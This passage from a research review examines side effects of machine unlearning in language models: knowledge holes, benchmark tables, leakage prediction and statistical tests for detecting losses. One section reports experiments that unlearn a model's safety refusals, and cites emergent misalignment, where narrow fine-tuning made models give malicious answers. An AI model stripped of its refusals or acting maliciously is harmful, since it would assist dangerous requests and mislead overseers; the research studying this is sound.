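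This happened in the first tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and CUT, an early form of RMU. CUT used a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance, whereas RMU uses a random one. The table shows the percentage of questions that two language models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
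|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Hazardous computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The larger model lost 38 points in ordinary computer security and 15 in computer science, but less than 4 on the whole exam. Both models scored near chance in virology after unlearning. The retain texts were general Wikipedia articles, so training on them did little to preserve knowledge of these subjects. The researchers had collected harmless biology papers to use as retain texts, but found that the method worked better when the retain texts differed clearly from the forget texts.

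The choice of direction can affect behaviour unrelated to the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and they also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer could use this effect deliberately, but a badly chosen direction might change a model in unwanted ways.

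### Holes that standard exams miss

In later experiments, language models still scored well on exams but failed on harmless questions close to the forget set. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested four unlearning methods in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. For three of them, the forget set was 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons. For the fourth, RMU, they used an existing model that had unlearned hazardous biology.

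The researchers took keywords from the forget texts and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They dropped questions that could be answered from the forget texts, which left 105 for RMU and 161 for the other methods. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 typically meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

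| Method | Average grade before | Average grade after | Answers graded 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, keeping outputs on retain texts close to the original | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retain texts and mismatched answers | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| NPO, plus training on retain texts | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
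| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

None of the original models' answers to these questions received a 1. NPO did best of the three methods that can be compared directly. It didn't lower the model's exam score, but the model still failed completely on almost a third of the questions. Ko and colleagues didn't retrain a model without the forget texts, but leaving 50 short texts out of training would hardly stop a language model from answering questions about cooking, so the method must have caused nearly all of this damage.

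Ko and colleagues also trained a language model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept those with the worst answers. Of the 75 such questions for RMU, 98.7% got nonsensical answers, the highest rate they report. This shows that failures exist well beyond the keywords, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that take both pictures and text. Their knowledge holes can come from the text, the picture or the combination, and the pattern depends more on the unlearning method than it does in text-only models.

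### Unlearning refusals on one subject

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning could have a similar effect.

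Mushtaq and colleagues used unlearning to remove a model's refusals rather than its knowledge. A company that tests its own network for weaknesses, for example, may want a model that answers questions about hacking but still refuses other harmful requests. The researchers collected a model's refusals on one subject, either cybersecurity or a broader category they called safety, and used NPO to make those refusals less likely. Then they measured how often the model refused requests on seven subjects. The table gives the refusal rates for six of these subjects in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model.

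| Requests about | Original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medicine and law | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

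Unlearning the cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety. Unlearning the safety refusals affected almost everything, and cybersecurity refusals fell by about 57 points, as much as the targeted safety refusals. Qwen, a second model of similar size, also refused far less on other subjects after unlearning safety refusals. Its exam scores barely changed, so an ordinary ability test would not have detected the change.

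This is good evidence that refusals on different subjects share parameters, but weak evidence of broad misbehaviour in Betley and colleagues' sense, because the researchers counted refusals and didn't test whether the models had become malicious. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests also fell from 51.5% to 10.5%, which suggests that it had simply become less likely to refuse anything. The safety prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests, so the deletion wasn't very narrow either.

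The experiment also can't separate damage by the method from the effect of the data. A model that had never trained on safety refusals might refuse less on other subjects too. When Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned the models to comply, without any unlearning, refusals on other subjects fell in much the same way, so the spread doesn't depend on NPO.

### Do better methods and retain data solve the problem?

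Researchers who develop unlearning methods can reasonably reply that crude techniques cause much of this damage. NPO avoids the collapse that gradient ascent causes, and the local teacher brought accuracy on retained couches from 33 points below the reference to 2. Other work aims to make RMU less damaging. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features alike and proposes a more selective version. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts the strength of the push to the size of the activations.

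Retain data also helps, but it mostly protects what it contains. Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the affected subjects to their training. In Mistral, this fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but recovered only 17 of the 57 points lost on bias. Three of the methods in Ko and colleagues' experiment used TruthfulQA as retain data, and the models' scores on TruthfulQA rose while their answers to neighbouring questions got much worse.

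Ko and colleagues then added the failed questions to the retain data and unlearned again from the original model. They did this three times, using newly found failures each time, and a new search always found more questions that the model failed. The share of keyword questions graded 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, although 100 of the 161 questions were in the retain data. They kept the retain data at 817 examples throughout, so a much larger and more varied set might work better.

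Like a weak filter, an unlearning method can appear harmless because it has removed little. One version of Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues' method did almost no damage to retained pictures, but it left accuracy on the deleted ones almost 4 points above the reference. Ko and colleagues repaired an unlearned model by training it to match the original model's answers to the failed questions. The repaired model no longer gave gibberish on any of the keyword questions, but it gave harmful answers to 90% of the requests it was supposed to have forgotten how to answer.

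Better unlearning methods could in principle avoid all the damage that retraining would avoid, because a retrained model would not have it. A developer who wants the model to do worse than a retrained one on a hazardous subject faces a stricter limit. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) prove for simple bell-shaped distributions that moving beyond a certain distance from the unwanted data must reduce accuracy on the wanted data. That distance is shorter when the two kinds of data are more alike.

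## How can side effects be predicted and detected?

Many of the side effects described so far barely changed average exam scores, so a developer has to know where to look for them. Unlearning usually does the most damage to whatever resembles the forget set. A developer can measure how closely other texts resemble the forget set before changing the model.

### Predicting damage from the texts alone

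In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how well such measurements predict damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by subject and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

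The table shows the averages for gradient ascent on Llama. The accuracy columns come from multiple-choice questions based on the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell almost as much in other subjects as in the forget set's own subject, so testing only closely related material would have missed much of the damage. The forget set had only 50 passages, so nearly all of the damage must have come from the unlearning method.

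Average perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other subjects for both models and all three methods. Gradient ascent on Qwen multiplied the forget set's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL never multiplied it by more than 1.65. Su and colleagues ran gradient ascent without using any retained texts to limit the damage.

They then tried to predict how much of the forgetting would leak to other texts, which they measured as

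leakage = ln(perplexity ratio on the other texts) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

A value of 0 means no leakage, and 1 means the model got as much worse on the other texts as on the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for texts on the same subject and 0.54 for texts on other subjects.

The predictor is a regression on 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, vocabulary and *embeddings* (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings). It does not require an unlearned model or, unlike influence functions, the model's gradients.

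The most informative feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. The farther apart they were, the less the damage spread, much as the damage from gradient ascent in linear regression depends on the overlap between two examples. Damage also spread more from forget sets whose passages closely resembled each other. Other weights are hard to interpret because the features overlap. For example, greater variation in the forget set's passage lengths predicted more damage when length was measured in characters, but less when it was measured in words.

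Su and colleagues tested the predictor on unseen subjects by holding out each of nine subjects in turn and keeping the tenth for a final test. They tried three kinds of regression. The table shows how much of the variation in leakage the best one explained across the nine subjects, and how well it did on the tenth.

| Model and method | Nine subjects, each held out in turn | Tenth subject |
|---|---|---|
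| Llama, gradient ascent | 82% | 57% |
| Llama, NPO | 82% | 56% |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen, NPO | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 83% | 87% |

The predictor is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test first, but not to replace the test. It is less clear how well the predictor ranks the risks. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across the two models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, under what appears to be the same procedure.

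A developer would also have to run dozens of unlearning experiments to train the predictor. For UNDIAL, a predictor using only the distance and similarity between the average embeddings worked as well as one using all 80 features, but it did clearly worse for the other two methods. A simple distance measure is therefore a reasonable start for anyone who can't run those experiments. Su and colleagues didn't test filtering, so it is unclear whether distance also predicts a filter's side effects.

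### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues used harmless keyword questions to find failures that exams had missed. They call these failures *knowledge holes*. A question reveals a hole if it is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

Keyword questions find only holes close to the forget set. To search further away, Ko and colleagues trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it tries. The question-writing model received the full reward for a valid question that made the unlearned model produce gibberish, less for one that led to a poor answer, and nothing for an invalid question. It also received a bonus for variety.

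The search found failures on subjects that few people would have listed as neighbours. After NPO was used to unlearn the texts about drugs and weapons, the model answered a question about catching butterflies with a string of repeated numbers and letters.

Standard tests missed most of the side effects in the model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Its score on an easy science exam went from 81.3% to 81.2%, and its conversation rating from 7.3 to 7.0 out of 10. The same tests gave some warning when the method was gradient ascent with mismatched answers, where the conversation rating fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

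With that method, most of the decline in answers to the keyword questions came late. After 600 steps, 4% of the answers about the forget set were still harmful, and the keyword answers had an average grade of 7.0, close to the original 7.3. After 740 steps, no harmful answers remained, but the grade had fallen to 3.4. A developer who tests the model at several points during unlearning can see how much its answers to other questions worsen as the last few harmful answers are removed. The model was already damaged at 600 steps, though, as the search found many holes in it too.

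Harmless requests may also fail because they are worded like harmful ones. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* took patterns from the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and used them in harmless tasks. RMU lowered the quality of one model's answers to these tasks by more than 79%, while that model's scores on general image tests fell only modestly.

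### How many questions does a small group need?

Once a developer has chosen the groups to test, each needs enough questions to reveal a loss. In the simplest case, the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / d².

Here d is the drop in accuracy to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its *power*, of detecting a real drop of size d.

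Suppose the original model answers 80% of questions correctly and the developer wants to detect a drop of 2 percentage points. If each model answers a different random set of questions, V is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The formula gives about 6,300 questions per model.

The test needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Suppose 4% of the answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by 2 points, but V is only about 0.06, because the other 94% of questions contribute no difference. About 1,200 questions are enough. Two models trained from scratch will probably disagree on more than 6% of questions, so the reduction may be smaller for a filter than for a light round of unlearning.

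With only 140 questions in a group, the smallest detectable drop is about 13 points if the models answer separate sets of questions. Even if they answer the same questions and only 6% of answers change, the smallest detectable drop is about 6 points, and a drop that large would require nearly all the changes to be for the worse.

A developer who can't find more questions can ask each one several times and average the results. In a 198-question example from Miller, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging should often help.

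Rewording existing questions helps less than adding new ones. A test with ten versions of each of 14 questions about a dialect may be little better than one with just the 14 questions. Miller found that treating related questions as independent can make the standard error look a third of its true size.

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at a 5% threshold and no real losses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer can use a stricter threshold of 0.25% for each test, but then needs nearly twice as many questions per group to detect a loss of the same size.

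### When a difference is not significant

A test with too few questions will often find no significant difference even when performance on a group has fallen a lot. For example, in the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models trained without viral proteins, the rank correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.294 for the family of viruses that includes dengue. This was nearly as large as the fall for retroviruses, but it wasn't statistically significant because only three experiments covered the family. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.614 to a rise of 0.025.

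*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an *equivalence test* for such cases. This checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they rule out a difference of exactly zero. The researcher first sets limits, such as 3 points in either direction, and then tests whether the true change could be above the upper limit or below the lower one. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the two models are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

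The table shows two tests of the same group, with limits of 3 points.

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 3 | −1.4 points | −4.7 to +1.9 |
| 1,400 | 50 | 30 | −1.4 points | −2.5 to −0.4 |

The smaller test finds no significant difference, but it is inconclusive because it can't rule out a loss of 4 points. The larger test finds a significant loss, but also shows that the loss is smaller than 3 points. A developer who looked only for significance would misinterpret both results.

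The limits of an equivalence test should reflect the smallest loss that would change the developer's decision. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting them in advance, because a researcher could otherwise widen them until the result passed. If 6% of answers change but accuracy stays the same, the test needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that any change in accuracy is within 2 percentage points. With 140 questions, the limits would have to be about 6 points to give the same chance.

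Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test for non-viral proteins, and had enough of them to set narrow limits.

### Two trainings on the same data

These calculations cover the noise from questions and answers, but models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ. When Ko and colleagues repeated gradient ascent with mismatched answers using three seeds, the average grade on keyword questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2. The standard deviation was 2.05, so some of the unlearned models were apparently much worse than others.

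The reported p-value of 0.016 for this drop matches a test that treats the results as nine independent measurements. But the nine are three sets of answers from each of three models, and answers from one model share its seed. The drop would probably not be significant in a test that counted only the three models.

Variation between random seeds matters when a developer is deciding whether to use a filter, because they need to know its average effect. Measuring that takes several training runs with the filter and several without it. A developer about to release a particular unlearned model can test that model directly, since a bad result is a problem whichever seed caused it.

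Detecting a side effect on a small group can take many training runs. In the couch experiment, the retrained classifiers' scores on couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point loss with 80% power would take about 17 training runs on each version of the data. More test pictures would reduce the variation due to borderline pictures, but not any variation that affects couches as a whole.

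### An audit before deleting

A developer can begin by listing the harmless subjects and groups that the deletion is most likely to affect. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this by finding the Wikipedia articles closest to a forgotten topic and having a language model write questions about each. Someone should still read the list, because the articles closest to Agent Orange, a herbicide used as a weapon, include ones about an album and a colour. The list should also include distant subjects, since some of the eight unlearning methods tested in the paper lowered accuracy at every distance from the forgotten topic. To find affected groups, the developer can count how often words for them appear in the data before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with captions.

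The next step is to train small models on the filtered and unfiltered data, with several seeds each. A third set of models, trained after deleting the same amount of text at random, shows how much of any drop in performance comes from having less data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data affect small and large models in consistent ways. However, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a slight change in small models' learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. With a very low rate, small models ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as larger, carefully tuned models did. That ranking used average loss, so it may not hold for every group.

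Tests on a small model can also miss side effects, because the model can't lose an ability it never had. Maiwald and colleagues' filter significantly worsened predictions about viral mutations only in the two largest of their five model sizes. If the unfiltered small model does little better than chance on a subject, the developer needs a larger model to test for side effects on that subject.

Then the developer tests each group separately, using the same questions for every model and limits set in advance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds the useful check of comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If the test finds a difference between them, the test is faulty. Kaplan also fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and found that its behaviour seemed almost unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but clearly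 worse with reasoning switched off. Developers should therefore test both settings if users can choose between them.

The developer can then use the confidence interval for each group to decide what to do. If the whole interval is within the limits, the deletion is acceptable for that group. If the interval is entirely below the lower limit, the developer can restore wrongly flagged texts, add similar harmless ones or give more weight to the remaining texts, and then test again. If the interval crosses a limit, the developer needs more test questions or more training runs. If neither is possible, the developer has to decide whether the deletion is worth a loss of unknown size, and should report the group as untested instead of unharmed.
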